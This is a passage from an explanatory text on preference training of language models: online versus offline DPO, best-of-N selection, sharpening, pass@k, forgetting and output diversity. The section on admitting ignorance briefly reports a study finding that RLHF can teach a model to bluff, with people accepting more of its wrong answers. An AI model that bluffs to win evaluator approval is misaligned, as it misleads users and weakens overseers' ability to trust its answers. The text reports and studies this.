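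Tang and colleagues also found that offline training barely improved on the SFT model when both answers in each pair came from a model that had finished online training, even though these answers were far better than the SFT model's own. Training helped more when at least one answer in each pair came from the SFT model. But the Olmo models and the models in Geng and colleagues' experiments improved with pairs written entirely by other models, so on-policy data are helpful but not essential.

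Offline training made the T5 models better judges than online training did, but the online models wrote better answers. The offline models ranked 60–70% of the pairs in the original dataset correctly, while the online models stayed below 50%. The separate preference models were better judges than either, which supports the idea that judging is easier to learn with a separate network.

How much the order of the data mattered depended on the loss and the model's size. When the model was trained simply to imitate the winning answer in each pair, the shuffled data worked about as well as online training. With larger models, up to 11 billion parameters, the shuffled data also came closer to online results on two of three tasks. The original offline data closed the gap more slowly.

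Tajwar and colleagues isolated the effect of training on current answers in another way. They kept the reward model and the batch size for each training step fixed, and varied how many answers the language model wrote at a time. The model trained on each collection before writing the next, so the answers in larger collections became more outdated. In one task, the reward favoured the shortest possible answers, which the starting model seldom wrote. Models trained on fresher answers learned faster and did better. In a second task, the reward favoured answers of average length, and freshness made little difference because the starting model already wrote such answers. Fresher answers also helped a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model learn from simulated human preferences over chat answers.

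The benefit seems to depend on how far training has to move the model. A simpler judge can't explain the differences between models, because every model within a task used the same reward model. A model that starts with short answers may not write any good long ones at first. But as it learns to write slightly longer answers, the reward model can compare those, and training can use the comparisons to move it further in the same direction. Fixed comparisons of short answers can't do this as directly.

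One of Swamy and colleagues' own results also fits this account. With the narrow dataset, whose summaries all came from the SFT model, online DPO starting from that model did only about as well as offline DPO. They expected this, because the reward model was only relabelling the same kind of summary. But judging these summaries was still easier than writing them, so under their theory one might have expected a separate reward model to help. It helped only after the language model had changed and written new summaries. Unlike the offline version, their online version also used the best and worst of 25 summaries, and a larger difference in quality can itself improve training.

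The two explanations are compatible. On-policy training requires judging a steady supply of new answers, and paying people to do this is expensive. A reward model trained on old comparisons can label the new answers cheaply. The reward model may help as much by making on-policy training possible as by restricting the search to simple judges.

Recent work tests the value of on-policy training at several model sizes, though it doesn't repeat the experiments on summaries. *Aletheia* (2026) describes language models trained to judge program code. On a test of picking the best of several answers, GRPO, which uses on-policy data, outperformed offline DPO by 23.3 points at 1.5 billion parameters and by 6.7 points at 14 billion. At the smaller size, offline training did worse than random guessing. Because the models were learning to judge, on-policy practice explains these results more naturally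 than a gap between judging and writing does. Larger models depended less on that practice, as in Tang and colleagues' experiments, but offline training did not match on-policy training at any size tested.

In on-policy training, a model also can't learn from an answer it never writes, but an outside source can supply such answers. The survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) describes online preference training mainly as a way of reshaping what a model already does. The model's new answers can still expose ranking mistakes that fixed pairs miss.

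### Forgetting less

Training a model on its own answers also limits how much of its earlier ability it loses. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared SFT with GRPO on mathematics, science questions and tool use, using a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. GRPO used only a right-or-wrong reward, with no KL penalty. At similar performance on the new task, the GRPO models' scores on unrelated tests barely changed, while the SFT models' scores fell much more.

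The best predictor of forgetting was the KL divergence between the trained model and the starting model, measured on the new task. In a small image-recognition experiment, where the team could train every model to completion, a curve based on this divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting. For the language models, it explained 71%.

The image experiment shows how two equally accurate models can differ so much in their divergence from the starting model. The task was to tell even digits from odd ones, and any even label counted as correct for an image of an even digit. Suppose the starting model gives even labels a total probability of 60% for an image of a 4, including 5% for the label 0. A model can become fully accurate by scaling up the probabilities of all the even labels in proportion, which gives a KL divergence from the starting model of $-\log 0.6\approx0.51$. If the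 training examples use 0 as the label, imitation also makes the model fully accurate, but the divergence is $-\log0.05\approx3.0$. Reinforcement learning tends towards the first solution because it strengthens correct answers that the model already gives.

Imitation can do as well as reinforcement learning with the right examples. When Shenfeld and colleagues used labels from the closest fully accurate solution, SFT caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. SFT on the answers of a model trained with reinforcement learning matched that model's results. The advantage therefore comes from which answers the model learns to give, and on-policy training is a convenient way to find them.

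These experiments used correctness instead of preferences, so they support only part of the case for RLHF. They may help explain why further SFT lowered the scores in the Olmo team's control experiment. Forgetting is also a poor explanation for DPO's success on fixed pairs, since DPO can move a model far from its starting point.

### Learning when to admit ignorance

A person who writes example answers usually doesn't know which facts the model has learned. For instance, a prompt might ask where an obscure painter was born, and the example might give the right town. If the model has learned this fact, SFT strengthens the connection between the question and the answer. If it hasn't, the example trains it to name a town without any basis. An example that says "I don't know" trains a model that has learned the fact to withhold it. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, made this argument for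 reinforcement learning in a 2023 lecture at Berkeley.

Feedback on the model's own answers can depend on what it knows. Suppose a correct answer earns one point, a wrong one loses $c$ points, and "I don't know" earns nothing. A model that would be right with probability $p$ earns $p-(1-p)c$ on average by answering, so it should answer only if

$$p>\frac{c}{1+c}.$$

With $c=1$ the threshold is 50%, and with $c=3$ it is 75%. The judge doesn't need to know $p$, because the model tries both guessing and admitting ignorance, and training strengthens whichever gets more reward. This works only if the model has some internal indication of when it is likely to be right.

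Experiments partly support both halves of the argument. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) found that as a model learned unfamiliar facts through SFT, it made more mistakes about facts it had already known. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models for Factuality*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) ranked pairs of a model's own answers by estimated accuracy and trained the model on them with DPO, after which it made fewer factual errors in biographies and medical answers. But a model can also make fewer errors by choosing safer claims, so this doesn't prove that it learned to recognise what it didn't know.

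The benefit also depends on judges noticing wrong answers. If they can't, $c$ is effectively zero or even negative, and always guessing is the best strategy. In experiments by Wen, Zhong and colleagues, people accepted more of a model's wrong answers after it had been trained with RLHF, so preference training can also teach a model to bluff.

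## Selection among answers the model could already give

Preference training may also help by making a model give its best answers more often, without teaching it anything new. The simplest example of this effect is best-of-$N$ sampling, in which a model writes $N$ answers to a prompt and a judge picks one. The model doesn't change, so the whole gain comes from selection.

### How little a model has to change

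We can measure the gain from best-of-$N$ by how often the chosen answer beats one more answer from the same model. If the judge is accurate and no two answers tie, this win rate is $N/(N+1)$. Each of the $N+1$ answers is equally likely to be the best, so the extra one is the best with probability $1/(N+1)$, and otherwise the chosen answer beats it.

To see how far selection moves the distribution of answers, give each answer a percentile $u$, the share of the model's answers that are worse. For a single draw, $u$ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The highest of $N$ draws has density $Nu^{N-1}$, so selection makes an answer at percentile $u$ likelier by that factor. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of the factor:

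$$\int_0^1 Nu^{N-1}\log\big(Nu^{N-1}\big)\,du=\log N+(N-1)\,\mathbb{E}[\log u]=\log N-\frac{N-1}{N}.$$

The last step holds because $\log u$ averages $-1/N$ under this density. The KL divergence is in nats because the logarithm is natural.

| $N$ | Win rate over one draw | KL divergence (nats) | Half of the chosen answers come from the top |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67% | 0.19 | 29% |
| 4 | 80% | 0.64 | 16% |
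| 16 | 94% | 1.84 | 4% |
| 64 | 98% | 3.17 | 1% |

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the KL formula, which many papers had treated as exact, is only an upper bound, and that $N/(N+1)$ is an upper bound on the win rate. Both bounds are nearly exact when the model rarely writes the same answer twice. The South Africa example has only two answers. Best-of-4 raises the share of responses that name Ramaphosa from 40% to 87%, with a KL divergence of 0.48 nats, and wins 74% of comparisons if ties count as half.

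These divergences are measured over whole answers. If a model's uncertainty averages half a nat per token, a typical 300-token answer has a log-probability of about −150, so 0.64 nats is a tiny change. Best-of-4 also never makes an answer more than four times as likely as it was under the original model. Other methods can't do much better at the same KL divergence. With the percentile as the reward, the closed-form RLHF solution gives the highest possible win rate at any given KL divergence, and at 0.64 nats that is 80.4%.

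Real gains from preference training are about as large as the gains from picking the best of a few answers. DPO raised the 7B Olmo Instruct model's AlpacaEval score from 21.8% to 43.3%. If the judge's choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula, the trained model would beat the SFT model about 73% of the time. The best of three SFT answers would beat another SFT answer 75% of the time. The score could therefore double without the model writing anything it couldn't write before.

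Actual preference training often moves a model much further than this. In the RLHF run that Ye and colleagues cite, the shift was at least 25 nats, equivalent to picking the best of about 200 billion answers. Much of that shift presumably changed the model's wording and habits but did little to raise the win rate.

### Why comparatively few labels can be enough

One comparison has two possible outcomes, so it carries at most one bit of information. An example answer contains far more, but most of it concerns wording that the model can already produce. If the model only has to select, the labels need to teach it which kinds of answers are better, and a rule such as "answer the question that was asked" applies to many prompts. This explains why tens of thousands of comparisons can visibly change a model trained on trillions of words, though it doesn't determine how many labels a developer needs.

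The judge doesn't need to be very accurate either. Suppose the judge's scores and the true quality of the answers both follow bell curves with a correlation of 0.5. The judge then ranks two-thirds of pairs correctly, about as often as some of the reward models in Razin and colleagues' experiments. Choosing answers with this judge gives a win rate of about 65% for best-of-4 and 74% for best-of-16.

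Selection requires many answers per prompt when good ones are rare. A model that gives a good answer once in a thousand attempts has to write about 700 answers for an even chance of producing one. In a dataset with two answers per prompt, the pair for a given prompt would almost never include a good answer.

### Selection without an outside judge

A model can also select among its own answers without any labels. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, define sharpening as any process that moves a model towards answers that score higher on a "self-reward", a measure of certainty calculated from the model alone. The simplest self-reward is the log-probability of the answer. Putting it into the closed-form RLHF solution gives

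$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\frac1\beta\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}=\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)^{\,1+1/\beta}.$$

Sharpening raises every probability to the same power and rescales the results, so it adds no outside information about quality. In the South Africa example, the reference model names Ramaphosa 40% of the time. Sharpening with $\beta=1$ squares both probabilities, which lowers his share to 31%, and $\beta=0.5$ lowers it to 23%. RLHF with $\beta=1$ and the labellers' rewards raises it to 75%.

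Whether sharpening helps depends on which answers are already likely under the model. As $1/\beta$ rises from zero, the average reward initially changes at a rate equal to the covariance between an answer's reward and its log-probability. Sharpening therefore helps at first if answers with higher reward tend to be more likely.

Huang and colleagues found that language models often assign higher probabilities to correct answers than to incorrect ones in reasoning tasks. The difference was noticeable for Phi-3.5-Mini, a small model, on problems in MATH. The team sampled 50 answers per problem and kept the one with the highest log-probability. Across seven models and six tasks, this often beat greedy decoding, which picks the most likely next token at each step. SFT on answers chosen this way also improved the models they trained.

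A model can improve by using its own probabilities because calculating the probability of a given answer is easy, but finding the most likely answer is hard. Suppose a model starts with "So" 60% of the time, followed by one of ten equally likely continuations, and with "Let" 40% of the time, always followed by the same continuation. Greedy decoding starts with "So" and produces an answer with a probability of 6%, while choosing the most probable whole answer gives the one that starts with "Let", which has a probability of 40%.

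### Sharpening compared with a reward for correct answers

If sharpening were enough, developers wouldn't need labels. The direct tests of whether it is enough use tasks in which a program or a simulated environment checks whether the model succeeded. Because the signal comes from these checks rather than from human preferences, the tests show how much an outside signal adds when it is almost free of error.

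Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie (2026), in *Beyond Distribution Sharpening*, trained three models on mathematics with the same reinforcement-learning method and changed only the reward. One version rewarded correct final answers, and the other rewarded answers that were likely under the starting model. Neither had a KL penalty, so a model would maximize the second reward by always writing the starting model's most likely answer.

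The table gives each model's pass@1, the chance that a single answer is correct, and pass@16, the chance that at least one of 16 answers is correct. MATH-500 is a set of 500 problems from MATH.

| pass@1 / pass@16 | Qwen2.5 3B, MATH-500 | Llama 3.2 3B, MATH-500 | Qwen3 4B, AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 58.3 / 87.5 | 38.2 / 76.3 | 29.5 / 45.6 |
| Sharpening, best checkpoint | 63.5 / 88.9 | 40.9 / 79.5 | 35.4 / 60.0 |
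| Sharpening, end of training | 19.6 / 26.3 | 1.9 / 2.7 | 12.0 / 23.3 |
| Reward for correct answers, end of training | 66.9 / 87.9 | 51.5 / 76.9 | 40.9 / 66.7 |

At its best checkpoint, sharpening raised pass@1 by a fifth to three-fifths as much as rewarding correct answers did. But finding that checkpoint requires problems with known answers, which are a form of outside information. With further training, all three sharpened models collapsed.

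The self-reward kept rising as accuracy fell, so the collapse wasn't a failure of optimisation. Long answers tend to have low log-probabilities, so the most likely answers are usually very short. When Mittal and colleagues calculated the self-reward over a fixed number of tokens, the sharpened models no longer collapsed. Qwen2.5 finished at 60.0 and Llama at 44.5, still well below the 65.8 and 50.6 they reached with correct-answer rewards in the same fixed-length setting.

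Milder sharpening did better in some cases. Raising the starting probabilities to the power of 1.25 ($\beta=4$ in the formula above) brought Qwen3 4B to 35.2 on AIME 2024 without a collapse. On HMMT 2025, the model's score rose from 9.4 to 15.3, close to the 16.6 it reached with rewards for correct answers. Both competitions have only about 30 problems, so small differences mean little. For Llama, the same setting left pass@1 almost unchanged and lowered pass@16 from about 76 to 64.

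Sharpening can also work without training. Beam search, which keeps several promising partial answers, scored 69.2 with Qwen2.5 3B on MATH-500, compared with 66.9 for the model trained on correct answers. On AIME 2024, it scored 30.0 with Qwen3 4B, hardly more than ordinary sampling. A model's own probabilities therefore helped identify good answers to problems it could usually solve, but were much less useful on harder problems, where developers most need improvement.

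### Many attempts before and after training

To test whether training with an outside reward only makes existing solutions more frequent, other researchers compare pass@$k$ before and after training. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$, its pass@$k$ on that problem is $1-(1-p)^k$, so even rare solutions count when $k$ is large. These researchers say a model has been sharpened when its pass@1 rises but its pass@$k$ for large $k$ does not. This usage is looser than Huang and colleagues' because the reward may come from outside the model.

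Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, found that the effect of reinforcement learning on pass@32 depends on whether SFT comes first. They pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens and applied reinforcement learning to versions saved along the way, rewarding correct answers. In the version saved after only 4 billion tokens, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 on GSM8K from about 2% to about 18% and also raised pass@32 substantially. When they applied SFT first, it raised both scores, and reinforcement learning then raised pass@1 further but slightly lowered pass@32.

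Their explanation is that SFT had already taught the model solutions to the same questions, so reinforcement learning mostly refined those. This is relevant to preference training, which normally comes after SFT. But their headline figures for the earliest versions exclude the runs in which reinforcement learning failed to make initial progress. SFT on about 23 solutions per problem also gave higher pass@8 and pass@32 than reinforcement learning, so varied examples can be a better source of new solutions.

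A rise in pass@$k$ doesn't prove that a model has learned something new. In Mittal and colleagues' experiment, sharpening alone raised Qwen3 4B's pass@16 on AIME 2024 from 45.6 to 60.0, although the model had only its own probabilities to learn from. A correct answer with a probability of 3% can be the most likely answer if the wrong ones are all different. Sharpening then makes it more frequent.

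The opposite pattern appears in finished public models. *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (Oh, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 pretrained models of 3 to 35 billion parameters with the versions their developers released after further training. The models had up to 128 attempts at tasks such as calling software tools and shopping on a simulated website. The released versions usually succeeded more often on the first attempt, but with more attempts the pretrained models often overtook them.

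The largest Gemma 4 model had an especially large gap on the shopping tasks. The pretrained version failed all 128 attempts on 12% of the tasks, and the released version did so on 44%. The share of tasks solved on every attempt also rose, from 0% in the pretrained version to 26% in the released one.

Oh and colleagues summarise such changes with what they call the sharpening tax, which was positive in 36 of 42 combinations of model and benchmark. It measures how much less a model's success depends on retries after training, so it can be positive even when the model has lost no ability. Suppose a model solves each task 2% of the time before training and 90% of the time afterwards. The trained model is better at any number of attempts, but its tax is about 0.28 on a scale from −1 to 1. The drop from 85% to 56% is much clearer evidence than a positive tax that the Gemma model lost solutions.

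The comparison wasn't entirely even. Only the pretrained models had a special prompt and more lenient parsing of their tool calls, which made the released models worse when the team tried them. The team also switched off the released models' extended reasoning. The developers of the released models haven't fully disclosed how they trained them, so nobody can attribute the losses to preference training in particular.

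### Why training can lose solutions

The optimum of the RLHF objective doesn't explain these losses. If correct answers get a reward of 1 and wrong ones get 0, the optimum multiplies the odds of success by $e^{1/\beta}$ on every prompt. With $\beta=0.5$, a success rate of 50% becomes 88%, and one of 1% becomes 7%. The success rate doesn't fall on any prompt, so pass@$k$ can't fall for any $k$. The losses must come from training that stops short of this optimum, from limits on what the model can represent, or from a reward that differs from success on the test.

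Experiments on two puzzle games suggest that the way answers are sampled during training partly explains why training can lower pass@128. Oh and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on the box-pushing game Sokoban. Ordinary PPO raised pass@1 from 20.7 to 46.5 but lowered pass@128 from 76.6 to 55.0. They then made sampling more random on prompts the model usually failed and less random on those it usually solved. This raised pass@1 to 61.1 and pass@128 to 69.7. The reward was the same, so at least part of the drop in pass@128 was avoidable without changing it.

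The objective can also put more weight on hard prompts. In ordinary training, raising a prompt's success rate from 0% to 10% adds as much to the objective as raising it from 90% to 100%, though the second is often easier. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (Matrenok, Menet and colleagues, 2026) proves that maximising pass@$k$ has the same optimum as ordinary training with each prompt's reward multiplied by $k(1-p^*)^{k-1}$, where $p^*$ is the prompt's success rate at the optimum. For $k=4$, the multiplier is 2.9 when $p^*$ is 10% and 0.004 when it is 90%. The same idea works in DPO, with a different $\beta$ for each prompt.

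### Choosing a method and finding a new one

An outside reward can teach a model when to use each of its methods, which sharpening can't do. Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on artificial arithmetic problems. Some asked for the result of a series of operations, which suits working forwards, while others gave the result and asked for the starting number, which suits working backwards. One version of the model learned only the forward method from its SFT examples, another learned only the backward method, and a third learned both from examples that used them at random.

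The team then trained all three with reinforcement learning on longer problems. The forward-only model levelled off at about 60% accuracy and the backward-only model at about 50%. The model that knew both methods reached at least 95%, mostly by learning which method to use for which problem. Its SFT examples had used the two methods equally often, and squaring two equal probabilities leaves them equal, so sharpening would have left the choice between methods random. The team saw no new methods emerge in training.

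Finding a new answer is harder if the reward is all or nothing. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) rewarded models only for writing a particular film quotation. A model that initially wrote it about 3.5% of the time learned it after 40 steps without progress. Another, which initially wrote it about 0.5% of the time, never learned it. But they also report that partial credit, such as for getting closer to the target text, can teach a model behaviour it almost never showed before.

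This matters for preference training because a reward model usually gives every answer a different score, even when all the answers are bad. Training can then move towards better answers in steps, as it did when Tajwar and colleagues rewarded unusually short answers. Repeated selection can therefore produce something new as the model's answers change, provided that the reward model still ranks them sensibly.

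### What preference updates change in the weights

If preference training mainly selects among existing abilities, one might expect it to change the model's weights in a simple way. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) examined these changes in *Preference Tuning as Spectral Update Reorganization*. They froze the original weights and trained small add-on matrices, a common method called LoRA. They then used singular value decomposition to split each change into a sum of at most 64 simple patterns, ordered by size, and separated the 16 largest, the "head", from the rest, the "tail".

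Researchers trained two versions of a model with DPO, one mostly on tasks that need a short calculation and the other on tasks that need several steps. Adding only the head to the original model produced most of the visible change in behaviour, while adding only the tail left the model almost as it was. When they combined the head from one version with the tail from the other, the result behaved more like the version that supplied the head.

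When Zhang and colleagues restricted every training step to the 16 largest patterns, the model improved on some tasks but did much worse than with unrestricted training, especially on unfamiliar problems. Training with only the smaller patterns produced little improvement.

The change was also less concentrated than the word "head" suggests. The team calculated its effective rank, which is roughly the number of patterns that contribute substantially to it. In a 0.5-billion-parameter model, the effective rank fell from 43.6 early in training to 41.5, and ended at 42.0. The preference pairs came from existing benchmarks and from tasks that a program can check. LoRA also limits the complexity of the change from the start. The results fit the idea that a few strong adjustments steer abilities the model already has, but a simple change to the weights could also add a new ability.

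### What selection does to variety

Selection tends to make outputs less varied. With best-of-16, half of the chosen answers come from the top 4% of what the model writes. In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (2023), Robert Kirk and colleagues found that RLHF models handled unfamiliar prompts better than SFT models but gave much less varied answers. Their finding concerns preference training, unlike most of the evidence on pass@$k$.

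Some of the lost variety may come from the raters. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) argues that people prefer familiar text, even when a less familiar answer is just as correct. Suppose a rater's reward is the true quality $q(y)$ plus $\alpha$ times the answer's log-probability under the reference model. The closed-form solution becomes

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\,e^{q(y)/\beta}.$$

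Human feedback then both improves the model and sharpens its distribution. If two equally good answers have probabilities of 60% and 40% and $\beta=0.1$, the split becomes 69 to 31 when $\alpha=0.1$ and 92 to 8 when $\alpha=0.5$. So a weak preference for familiar text can remove most of the variety between equally good answers if the KL penalty is also weak. Real raters also favour some kinds of less likely text, such as long answers.

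A model can become less varied overall and still offer users more good answers to choose from. Suppose a prompt has 20 good answers, and a model gives each 0.5% of the time, so 10% of its answers are good. After preference training, it gives eight of them 10% of the time each and never gives the other twelve. Somebody who asks 20 times would see about two different good answers before training and seven afterwards. The original model would show more different good answers only after about a hundred attempts.

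*Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (Shypula, Li and colleagues, 2025) found something similar in real models. When the team counted only answers that met a quality standard, preference-trained models produced more variety in meaning than pretrained or SFT models, mainly because more of their answers met it.
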